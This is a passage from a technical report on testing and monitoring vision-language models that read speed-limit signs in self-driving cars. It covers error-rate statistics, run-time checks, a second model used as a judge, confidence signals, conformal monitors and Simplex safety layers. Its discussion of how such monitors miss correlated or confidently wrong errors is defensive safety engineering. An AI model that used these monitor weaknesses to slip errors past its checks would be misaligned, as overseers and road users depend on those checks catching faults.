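The event score makes up for much of this. An event is a change in the legal limit or a change on the car's display, and the two have to match within two seconds. A village with two limit changes counts as much as a long motorway section with two. A hallucinated sign lowers the score because the display changes when the legal limit hasn't. However, the event score covers only the types of speed limit the manufacturer says the system can handle. A manufacturer that doesn't claim to support time-dependent limits loses no event points when its system gets them wrong, though the distance score still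 includes them.

The protocol doesn't define "> 80 -10%". The draft, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024), had "> 80%", so the final version probably adds a tolerance, which may lower the threshold to 70%. That could decide whether a car gets the points. In Thatcham Research's comparison, for example, the MG ZS got 74.3% of speed limit changes right, although Thatcham used different roads and its own way of counting.

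Both marks depend on the testers always knowing the true limit. Euro NCAP's *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026) specifies how to record it. One camera films the road and another films the dashboard. The road camera must capture a legible image of any speed-limit sign 5 to 20 metres ahead, by day and by night. If a manufacturer disputes a result, the testers can compare the recorded sign with the recorded display.

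A drive like this can rank cars. Suppose a 2,000 km route has 500 events and a car gets 80% of them right. If the events are independent, the car's long-run score is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 80%. But the same drive might include only 20 signs showing 30, far too few to measure how often the car reads a 30 as an 80. Euro NCAP's test for lorries includes a road drive of only 100 km. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Speed Assist Systems Test Protocol* (2025) explains that the test is meant as an independent check on the manufacturer's own evidence, not to provide statistically significant evidence.

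### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a model reads n signs and gets none wrong. If its true error rate is p and the signs are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any error rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

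p ≈ 3 / n.

If a model reads n signs without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 300 signs without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the model has to read about 30,000 signs without an error. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, so the test needs about 46,000 signs.

A test can also allow for a few errors, but then it has to be larger:

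| Errors in the test | Signs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 78,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 30,000 signs, finds an error and then continues to 47,000 has given the model two chances to pass, so the true confidence is below 95%.

A model that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, has about a 22% chance of reading 30,000 signs without an error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 74%. A carmaker that wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs either a model much better than the target or a larger test that allows some errors.

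In the work-zone study by Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, the system read 21 signs and gave none of them a wrong value. With so few signs the 3/n shortcut is slightly off, and the exact formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13.

About 13% of readings could still give the wrong value. The signs all showed 25 or 55 mph, and no VLM was used to read them, so the result doesn't cover other speed limits or VLMs.

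An upper bound is a cautious figure, and engineers sometimes want a best estimate as well. Zero errors divided by 21 signs is zero, which nobody should put into a risk calculation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends

(errors + 1) / (trials + 2),

which follows from treating every error rate as equally likely before the test. For the 21 signs it gives 1/23, or about 4%. In the framework's own example, three sensor channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials, so the estimates should be about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. (The printed results are ten times too small.)

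Drug researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. The advice applies to sign tests too. If a faulty scoring program accepts "130" as a correct reading of a 30 sign, even 30,000 signs without a recorded error are very weak evidence that the model reads signs correctly.

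### Counting signs, not frames

A camera takes many images of each sign, so 30,000 images are easy to collect. At 50 km/h, a car takes 1.1 seconds to go from 20 metres to 5 metres before a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 32 images in that time. With 1,000 signs, a tester would have about 32,000 images.

These are not 32,000 independent readings. If mud has filled the left side of a 3, it does so in all 32 pictures, and a model that reads the first as 80 will probably read most of the others as 80 too. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

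equivalent independent readings = m × k / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of signs, m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ measures how closely errors in frames of the same sign go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model gets either all the frames of a sign wrong or none. For 1,000 signs with 32 frames each and no errors:

| ρ | Equivalent independent readings | Upper bound on the error rate |
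|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1 | about 7,800 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | about 1,900 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

A tester who treats the frames as independent could therefore claim an error rate about 30 times lower than the test supports. A test without errors cannot be used to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to compare. It is safer to count each sign once and score the car's final reading after all the frames.

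Results from different signs can be related too. Signs on the same street are often the same age and equally dirty, and the signs on a single drive are read in the same weather. The 21 signs in the work-zone study came from nine drives. If the model tended to read all the signs on a drive correctly or all of them incorrectly, the study would contain only nine independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 13% to 28%. Driving past the same sign 100 times also adds little evidence, except about how changing light and weather affect the model's readings.

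Engineers need new test signs after using the old ones to fix errors. If the model misreads 12 signs and they retrain it and repeat the same test, a clean result mostly shows that they fixed those 12 errors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data so that it can't influence their work even indirectly. A new version of the model needs new signs, and so does a changed prompt, because rewording a question can change a VLM's answers. A company that updates its model every month would need 30,000 new signs a month to keep making the same claim, unless it could show that the old results still apply.

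*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses Bayesian methods that combine test results with earlier evidence, which can reduce the number of new tests. The size of the reduction depends on how well a company can justify the earlier evidence. An older model's record is useful only if there is good reason to think the new model is no worse, and retraining can introduce errors that the old model didn't make.

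### Rare confusions need their own samples

Even a test with 30,000 independent signs may give only a loose bound on the rate of the error that matters most. Suppose a tester collects the signs at random and 5% of them, or 1,500, show a limit of 30. If the model never reads one of these as 80, the upper bound on the rate of that error is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. The overall result of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 signs is still correct, but it mostly reflects performance on the common limits.

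To show that the model reads a 30 speed limit sign as 80 less than once in 10,000 times, the tester needs 30,000 signs that show 30. A random sample would need about 600,000 signs to include that many. Searching recorded drives for places with a 30 limit and testing those separately is much less work, as long as the search doesn't depend on the model under test. If the tester used the model to find the signs, the ones it had misread as 80 would be missing from the sample.

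People who monitor drug safety split their data the same way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n bound also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup. If a drug trial has 3,000 patients but only 60 are over 80, and none of those 60 has a certain side effect, the side effect could still occur in about 1 in 20 people over 80.

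If the tester splits the test into ten parts, each with its own 95% bound, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can reach about 40%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the tester can use 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the 3 in the formula to 5.3. Each confusion would then need about 53,000 signs. Few companies could collect that many for every pair of limits, so it makes sense to reserve the largest samples for the most severe confusions.

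### Selected hard cases

Testers can find errors with far fewer signs if they choose difficult ones. Suppose a model misreads only muddy 30 speed-limit signs at night. It misreads 5% of these, and they make up 0.2% of the signs on the road, so it misreads 1 in 10,000 signs overall. A random test of 1,000 signs from the road has about a 10% chance of including at least one error. If the tester instead picks ten difficult kinds of sign, including this one, and tests 100 of each, the chance rises to over 99%.

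The selected test doesn't always do better. Suppose the weakness is in ordinary 50 signs, which make up 60% of those on the road, and the model misreads 1 in 1,000 of them. A random test of 1,000 signs includes about 600 of these signs and has a 45% chance of finding an error. The selected test includes only 100 and has a 10% chance. Zhao and colleagues derive the general result that selected tests are better at finding a fault when it affects situations that are rare on the road but well represented in the test, while random driving is better when those situations are common.

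They also warn that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Similarly, a team that spends a year on unusual signs in unusual weather may fix many errors that no customer would ever have encountered.

The error rate on a selected test differs from the error rate on the road. In the muddy-sign example, the model would make about 5 errors on the 1,000 selected signs, or 0.5%, which is 50 times its rate on the road. Weighting the results for each kind of sign by how common it is corrects this, but requires knowing how common muddy 30 signs are at night. If they make up 1% of signs rather than 0.2%, the road error rate is five times as high.

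Testing too few of the easy signs is also a problem. If the model reads 100 signs of each kind without error, the upper bound on its error rate for each kind is 3%. If most signs on the road are ordinary clean ones, the weighted result can't rule out a road error rate of nearly 3%, even though the model misread none in the test. A carmaker therefore needs selected signs to find weaknesses and a large random sample to estimate the road error rate.

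### Simulated signs

A simulator can produce a million signs overnight, with the right answer for each. The difference between an error rate from simulation and one from the road has three parts:

- chance in the simulated sample
- chance in the real sample
- the simulator's bias, which is the true difference between how often the model fails in simulation and how often it fails on the road

Testing on more simulated signs makes the estimate more precise, but only for the kinds of signs the simulator draws. If it draws every sign clean and sharp, even a million signs won't show how well the model reads dirty or blurred ones.

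Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator against real driving before relying on it. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want at least 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give 83%. Doubling the number of simulated situations raises the confidence to 91%, and the simulator passes only after an improvement.

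They then run 50,000 situations in the improved simulator and estimate a simulated near-miss rate of 2.7% to 3.0%. The rate on the road is much less certain, because the check allowed the simulator to differ from the road by up to 2 percentage points. That tolerance would be useless for sign reading, because it is 200 times the target of 1 in 10,000.

The check is even weaker when errors are rare. Suppose a model reads 200 real signs and 100,000 simulated ones without a mistake. The two results agree, but the 200 real signs are still consistent with an error rate of 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues point out that a small real sample will usually contain no failures when failures are rare, so a poor simulator can pass. They suggest also looking at how well the simulator models the physics and how carefully its developers built it, and repeating the comparison as real data comes in.

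Simulated signs are still useful for finding weaknesses. An engineer can vary the distance, angle and dirt on a 30 sign step by step and see when the model starts to read it as 80. The engineer can then find real signs in those conditions and measure the error rate on them.

### From errors per sign to errors per hour

Safety targets for vehicles are often rates per hour of driving, while a sign test gives a rate per sign. The conversion is

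errors per hour = signs per hour × error rate per sign.

In the work-zone study, the car passed 39 signs in about 35 minutes, or 67 an hour. Road works have unusually many signs, so the table also includes a quieter route with 20 an hour:

| Error rate per sign | At 20 signs an hour | At 67 signs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One error every 5 hours | One error every 1.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | One error every 50 hours | One error every 15 hours |
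| 1 in 10,000 | One error every 500 hours | One error every 150 hours |

An error every 500 hours may be less than one a year for a private driver. But if 100,000 cars running the same model each drive for an hour a day, they will make about 200 errors a day. The work-zone system read 21 signs in 35 minutes, or 36 an hour. Its error rate could be as high as 13%, which would be almost five wrong values an hour.

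Some errors happen between signs. In Brussels, the Tesla often displayed 30 correctly, then switched to 50 a few seconds later with no new sign. A per-sign error rate would miss this failure if the tester recorded only the first reading, but testers can measure it per hour instead. After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/T per hour, so 2,000 hours without one show with 95% confidence that it happens less than about once in 670 hours.

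To estimate injuries from errors, an engineer also needs the probability that an error hurts someone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* works through an example in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane 0.02 times an hour. In simulation, each occurrence has a probability of 0.000056 that someone suffers an injury at or above a chosen severity. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 such injuries per million hours, roughly ten times the example's budget of about one per ten million hours.

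The same calculation can set a target for the sign reader. Suppose a driverless car passes one 30 sign an hour, and one in 1,000 cases of reading it as 80 leads to a serious injury. To stay within one injury in ten million hours, the car may misread at most 1 in 10,000 of these signs as 80, and even that rate would account for all the injuries allowed from every hazard combined. Showing that the car meets this limit takes about 30,000 signs that show 30.

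If another part of the car caught nine out of ten of these misreadings, the model could make ten times as many, and about 3,000 signs would be enough. The carmaker would then have to show that the other part catches nine out of ten, including misreadings of signs that are hard for both.

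## Checks that run while the car is driving

A car on the road doesn't have the correct reading of a sign to check against, so a run-time check can only compare the VLM's answer with another source, such as a map, another sign-reading system or the VLM's own answer when the question is repeated. The comparison exposes an error only if the other source doesn't share it.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Delay |
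|---|---|---|---|
| List of legal limits | 28 or 800 | 80 read from a 30 sign | Almost none |
| Agreement across frames | Glare or blur in a few frames | Mud, which looks the same in every frame | About 1 second for 15 frames at 15 per second |
| Map | Misreadings that differ from the recorded limit | Misreadings that match an outdated entry | Almost none |
| Separate sign classifier | Mistakes peculiar to the VLM | Signs that are hard for both | Little, if it runs in parallel |
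| Repeated answers | Unstable answers | An error the model makes every time | At least one more answer |
| Second VLM as judge | Some of the first model's errors | Errors both models make | At least one more answer |
| Confidence | Near ties | Confident errors | Almost none |

A carmaker could tighten the list by allowing 80 only outside towns. The software would then have to determine whether the car is in a town, usually from the map.

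The map is valuable because its errors have different causes from the camera's. Mud, fog and low sun affect every system that reads signs through the camera, but they don't affect a map database. However, the map often lacks temporary limits at roadworks. A wrong map can also override a correct camera reading, which is one possible explanation for the Tesla that displayed 50 in Brussels after reading 30.

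### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two readers each get 1 sign in 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 sign in 10,000, so they agree on a wrong value at most that often. If they always fail on the same signs, they can agree on a wrong value once in every 100 signs, and the second reader adds nothing. Between these extremes, with error rate p and correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

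| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Only one wrong, so they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% of signs |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | never |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint errors about 11 times as common. As the last column shows, a monitor that raises few alarms is ambiguous, because two readers that rarely disagree may both be good or may be failing together.

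Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

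Those were text questions, and there is less evidence on images. In their fast modes, all four models in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* gave the same direction for only 31.8% of the eye-chart symbols, so comparing their answers would have exposed many errors. But in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) shows six questions about images that three different VLMs all got wrong with a confidence above 0.99.

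A conventional classifier is probably a better check on a VLM than a second VLM, especially if it receives a full-resolution crop from a second camera. In the Clemson experiments, shadows fooled conventional networks far more often than VLMs, which suggests that the two types of system have partly different weaknesses. But neither can recover a digit hidden by mud, so a carmaker should run both on the same labelled signs and count the signs that both misread, rather than multiply their error rates, which would assume that their errors are independent.

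### Asking the same model again

A carmaker without a second reader can ask the VLM several times and compare its answers. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *BetterCheck*, tested this on 500 front-camera images from 20 drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, with GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V. The method works like this:

1. The model describes the same image three times, in short sentences that each name one type of object, such as "There are cars."
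2. A program splits each description into its sentences.
3. The same model receives one sentence and one of the other descriptions, without the image, and answers yes or no to whether the description supports the sentence.
4. The program repeats this for the remaining description, and sentences with too little support are removed.

Here is how that could work on a street with a 30 sign and a cyclist:

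| Statement | Descriptions that include it | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are cars | 3 of 3 | Yes | Kept |
| There is a parking meter | 1 of 3 | No | Removed |
| There is a cyclist | 1 of 3 | Yes | Removed |
| The speed limit is 80 | 3 of 3 | No | Kept |

The check removes the invented parking meter, but also the cyclist, whom the model noticed only once. The wrong speed limit has full support.

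People judged every sentence against the image, so the researchers could measure how well the check worked:

| | GPT-4o | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences correct before the check | 99.6% | 85.6% |
| Correct sentences kept | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Wrong sentences kept | 59.1% | 74.9% |
| Sentences correct after the check | 99.7% | 89.0% |

The check let most of the wrong sentences through. For each wrong sentence it removed, it also removed roughly 50 correct ones from GPT-4o's descriptions and about three from LLaVA's. GPT-4o made so few mistakes that its 59.1% may rest on only a few dozen sentences. (The published self-check results for MiniCPM-V are identical to those from an earlier comparison with the dataset's labels, which looks like a copying error.)

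LLaVA repeatedly reported fire hydrants and parking meters that weren't there. When the same error appears in more than one description, the check counts the repetition as support, which may explain why three quarters of LLaVA's wrong sentences passed. The check also can't restore anything that all three descriptions left out.

If a model reads a particular 30 speed limit sign as 80 with probability s, then k independent answers will all be 80 with probability sᵏ. At s = 0.6, three answers agree on 80 only 22% of the time, so the check usually detects the model's uncertainty. At s = 0.99, they agree on 80 in 97% of cases. At temperature 0, the answers should be nearly identical, so repeating the question gives the car almost no new information.

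On the eye charts, consistency and accuracy could differ widely. When every symbol on a chart pointed the same way, Gemini in its fast mode gave all of them the same label in 96% of trials, but its accuracy across all the charts was 43.0%. On the chart where every symbol pointed up, Claude in its fast mode got none right. It mostly read them as pointing down, and repeating the question would have confirmed that wrong answer.

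Speed limits are easier to compare than descriptions. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that majority voting needs answers that match exactly. Numbers can match exactly, so a short program can compare them without a language model judging whether one sentence supports another.

### A second model as judge

In a 2026 study, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had GPT-4o do the checking instead. LLaVA listed the objects in each nuScenes image five times, and GPT-4o compared the first list with each of the other four. This check had the opposite problem, rejecting 633 of 690 correct answers while letting through only 5 of 310 wrong ones. Averaging its success rates on correct and wrong answers gives 53%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. The study must have used a looser standard for correct answers here,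 because only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists matched the human labels exactly in the main test.

Each response took about six seconds on average, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 133 metres. Even if all five lists were generated in parallel, followed by all four comparisons in parallel, the car would travel about 267 metres before the verdict arrived. A faster model would shorten the delay, but the comparisons still couldn't start until the lists were ready.

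A judge can also approve an error that it would have made. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

For VLAs, a judge can compare the planned path with the model's written explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) collected 150 explanations and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. People found a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable ones, 26 had a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

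The best of the four judges, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 18 of those 26 mismatches from the path's coordinates alone and raised 15 false alarms. When it was also given the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map, it caught 21 and raised four false alarms. All four judges improved with the lane data. Without it, a car following a bend could seem to be changing lanes.

This check can miss unsafe paths that match their explanations. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and the judge with lane data flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe paths it missed did exactly what their explanations described. Similarly, if a VLA misreads a 30 sign as 80, writes that it is speeding up because the limit is 80, and then speeds up, its path is consistent with its explanation.

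### Confidence

The confidence level a VLM writes in its answer is just more generated text. Calculating confidence from the token probabilities takes little computation, but it helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower values than right ones.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on five models small enough to be candidates for use in cars. They measured separation, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 50%. They also measured the calibration gap, the average difference between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. These are the results on questions about nuScenes scenes, with clean images and with artificial glare:

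| Model | Accuracy, clean / glare | Separation, clean / glare | Calibration gap, clean / glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% / 29.5% | 67.0% / 60.0% | 49.5 / 63.4 points |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% / 29.8% | 63.5% / 55.1% | 54.7 / 63.3 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% / 37.2% | 64.7% / 52.1% | 29.5 / 40.4 points |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% / 36.4% | 61.6% / 54.9% | 23.8 / 22.0 points |
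| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% / 45.1% | 51.7% / 55.2% | 19.1 / 21.9 points |

Glare cut Qwen3.5's accuracy by 12.6 points and widened its calibration gap by 13.9 points. The model apparently stayed just as confident while making more mistakes. On questions from French driving-theory tests, separation was only 49.0% to 56.6% even with clean images.

A small calibration gap is not enough either. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the car can't use that confidence to decide which answers to reject. DriveFusionQA came close to this on the driving-theory questions, with the smallest gap of the five models and a separation of 49.0%.

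Zhang suggests another signal, which is how much the output probabilities change when software blurs the part of the image that the question is about and asks again. If the VLM still gives 80 the same probability after the sign is blurred, it probably wasn't reading the sign. A car could run this grounding test on the road, though it needs one more pass through the model. For one model, separation between right and wrong answers reached 85% to 87% on mathematics and science questions, but was typically 45% to 60% on simpler visual questions. The test also can't catch a model that reads the sign and gets the digit wrong.

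### Answers that include more than one limit

Instead of rejecting uncertain answers, a system can return every speed limit that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at a known rate. An engineer collects n labelled signs that show 30 and gives each the score 1 − P(30), where P(30) is the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position

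⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 signs and α = 0.1, that is the 90th score. On the road, the system keeps 30 in the set whenever 1 − P(30) is no higher than the threshold. Every other limit has its own threshold, from its own signs.

The muddy sign described at the start had 0.55 for 80 and 0.43 for 30. Subtracting these from 1 gives scores of 0.45 for 80 and 0.57 for 30. If the thresholds are 0.5 for 80 and 0.7 for 30, both scores are below their thresholds, so both speed limits stay in the set. The car's output then includes 30 as a possible limit, whereas the plain answer would have been 80.

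The guarantee is that sets for signs showing 30 will include 30 at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce large sets. The guarantee also requires the new signs to resemble the calibration signs, as if someone had randomly split them all into two groups. The miss rates that matter here require many calibration signs. To allow only 1 miss in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 calibration signs showing 30. With fewer, the formula keeps 30 in every set.

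*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to planned paths in a simulator. A VLM received a camera image with the path drawn on it and predicted whether following the path would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. The target was to flag 90% of the paths that would cause a collision in that time.

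| Monitor | Colliding paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, plain answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, plain answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibrated monitors nearly met the target, but only by raising alarms on about half of all safe paths, too many for a car to brake for each one. When the researchers calibrated Qwen3-VL's own output probabilities instead of a linear probe on its internal state, the false alarm rate rose to 95.6%. As with vehicle speeds, the model's internal state contained useful information that didn't appear in its answers.

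Marques and colleagues acknowledge that consecutive frames of a drive look alike, which breaks the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable, as if shuffled together. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) handles the same problem in agents that follow route instructions by calibrating on the worst score from each journey. A sign reader could use one score per sign, which matches the advice to count signs rather than frames.

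### When the camera and the map disagree

Suppose a car is driving at 30 on a road that the map lists as 30. It passes some traffic cones, and the VLM reads a sign as 80. The value is legal, twenty frames agree, and three repeated answers agree. Several things could have happened:

| Explanation | Applicable limit |
|---|---|
| The VLM misread a 30 sign | 30 |
| The sign belongs to a faster road alongside | 30 |
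| The map still holds an old roadworks limit | 80 |
| The sign shows a temporary limit of 60 | 60 |

Suppose the VLM misreads one 30 sign in 1,000 as 80, and one road in 1,000 that the map lists as 30 actually has a limit of 80. These errors are equally common, so when the VLM reads 80 and the map lists 30, each is about equally likely to be wrong. Even if the VLM is right 99.9% of the time, its reading deserves much less trust when a good map contradicts it.

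Driving at 80 km/h on a 30 km/h street could kill someone, whereas staying at 30 on an 80 road adds 75 seconds per kilometre and annoys the drivers behind. The car should therefore stay at 30 and look for more evidence, for example by passing a full-resolution crop to the separate classifier. If that result is also unclear, the car waits for the next sign. If both systems clearly read 80 there, the car can speed up and report the map entry for correction. If they read 30, it discards the earlier reading.

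Using the lower of the VLM's and the map's speed limits is harder when the car is already travelling at 80 km/h. If the VLM reads 80 and the map's limit drops to 30, the car may be entering a village, or it may be on a motorway while the map places it on a service road next to it. Braking hard would be dangerous on the motorway, as would staying at 80 in the village. Slowing at 1 metre per second squared brings the car down to about 69 km/h in three seconds, which gives the other checks time to finish. Houses, pavements and crossings are reasons to keep slowing, while a central barrier and several lanes in each direction suggest that the map may be wrong.

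Always choosing the lowest speed limit makes the car slow needlessly more often as the number of sources grows. If three sources each give a limit that is too low on 1 sign in 200, and these errors are independent, the lowest of the three is too low on about 1.5% of signs. At 20 signs an hour, the car slows needlessly every three to four hours. That may be tolerable if the car brakes gently, but not if it brakes hard each time with a lorry behind it.

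Roadworks need a separate rule. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues designed their system to apply a speed limit only if it has read one. This avoids needless slowing, but a car that misses the sign passes the workers at its old speed. The system also detects roadworks, so a carmaker could use it to stop the car from speeding up until it has left the zone.

What the car does about the person inside depends on the level of automation:

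- **Driver assistance (up to Level 2).** The display can show that the limit is uncertain, though frequent warnings will teach drivers to ignore them.
- **Level 3.** The system can ask the person to take over, but someone who has been reading needs time to understand the road. If that takes ten seconds, the car travels 222 metres at 80 km/h, so it should already be slowing when it asks.
- **Level 4.** The system has to choose a speed that is acceptable under every plausible explanation, which is usually the lower limit approached gently.

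Delay in checking a speed limit reading matters mostly when the new limit is lower, because the car keeps driving too fast while it waits. Waiting to accept a higher limit only loses a little time. It makes sense for the car to ease off the accelerator at the first plausible lower reading and finish the checks while slowing, but to finish every check before speeding up.

### Limiting what the VLM can command

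All these checks miss some wrong answers. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. Engineers can accept this and limit how a wrong answer affects the car.

The classic design for runtime checks is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller handles most of the control but has no safety guarantee. A simple, safe controller can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor determines when to switch to it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this separation for systems that include large AI models, so that not every safety claim depends on the model being correct.

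For speed limits, the simple part can be a short set of rules between the VLM and the speed controller:

| The VLM returns | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| A lower limit than the current one | Accept it, with braking of at most 2 metres per second squared |
| A higher limit that the map confirms | Accept it from the sign onwards |
| A higher limit that the map doesn't confirm | Keep the current limit and gather more evidence |
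| "Unreadable" or no usable answer | Use the lower of the current limit and the map's |

Engineers can check rules like these for every possible input, which they can't do for all the images a VLM might receive. With 15 legal limits, the VLM's output has 17 possible values, including "no sign" and "unreadable". The map's value has 16, including "unknown", and the current limit has 15. A program can check all 4,080 combinations in a moment to verify that the limit never rises without confirmation.

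The rules still depend on correct inputs. If the map wrongly lists 80 km/h for a village street and the VLM misreads the 30 sign as 80, the rules will approve 80 every time. A speed limit based on how far the car can see adds some protection. With the earlier figures of a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car that can see only 20 metres of clear road must stay below about 49 km/h to stop in time. This doesn't enforce the 30 limit, but it prevents the car from driving at 80 between parked cars, even if the map and the VLM are both wrong.

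A VLA may never output a speed limit, so the rules have to act on its planned path. They can calculate the planned speed from the spacing of the path's points and reduce it if it exceeds a limit from an independent source. Many existing monitors don't check speed against a limit. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work has mainly checked whether a plan avoids collisions, stays on the drivable road and is physically possible. A path down an empty village street at 80 km/h would pass all three checks. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex monitor for a driving VLA that compares the path with the navigation command, such as "turn left", and hands control to a cautious controller when they conflict. The monitor would need a similar comparison to enforce speed limits.

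The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which is already on the road, uses a related design. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes its software as an end-to-end AI system with a conventional safety system running in parallel. This is the supplier's own account, and it doesn't identify the AI system as a VLM. It also doesn't specify where the conventional system gets its speed limit, a detail also missing from Waymo's posts about its checking layer.

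## Building and judging the safety case

A carmaker that has tested its sign reader and added run-time checks still has to convince someone else that the car is safe enough, which is the purpose of the safety case. Four documents guide engineers who write a safety case for a learned component.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list what a fault could do in each driving situation, then rate the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, how common the situation is from 1 to 4, and how hard the harm is to avoid from 1 to 3. The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into an ASIL, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7.

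Suppose a fault makes a car adopt a speed limit of 80 on a street where the limit is 30. Severity is rated 3 because someone could die, and exposure is rated 4 because such streets are common. If most attentive drivers would brake in time, controllability is rated 2 and the total is 9, which is ASIL C. In an empty taxi nobody can brake, so controllability is rated 3 and the total is 10, which is ASIL D.

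A system's safety integrity level determines how strictly engineers have to develop and test it. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code their tests have run. This code coverage is a poor measure of how well they have tested a neural network, because nearly every image runs through the same code. One photograph of a clean sign can run almost all of it. The network's learned weights, rather than any particular line of code, determine whether it reads a digit as a 3 or an 8.

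ISO 21448, which fits misreadings more closely, requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and show that the car stays within that limit. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet, and keep watching for them after the car goes on sale.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component, such as a maximum rate of misreading a 30 sign as 80. They also have to specify, collect, check and maintain its data. If the ODD includes muddy signs at night, the data requirements should cover them.

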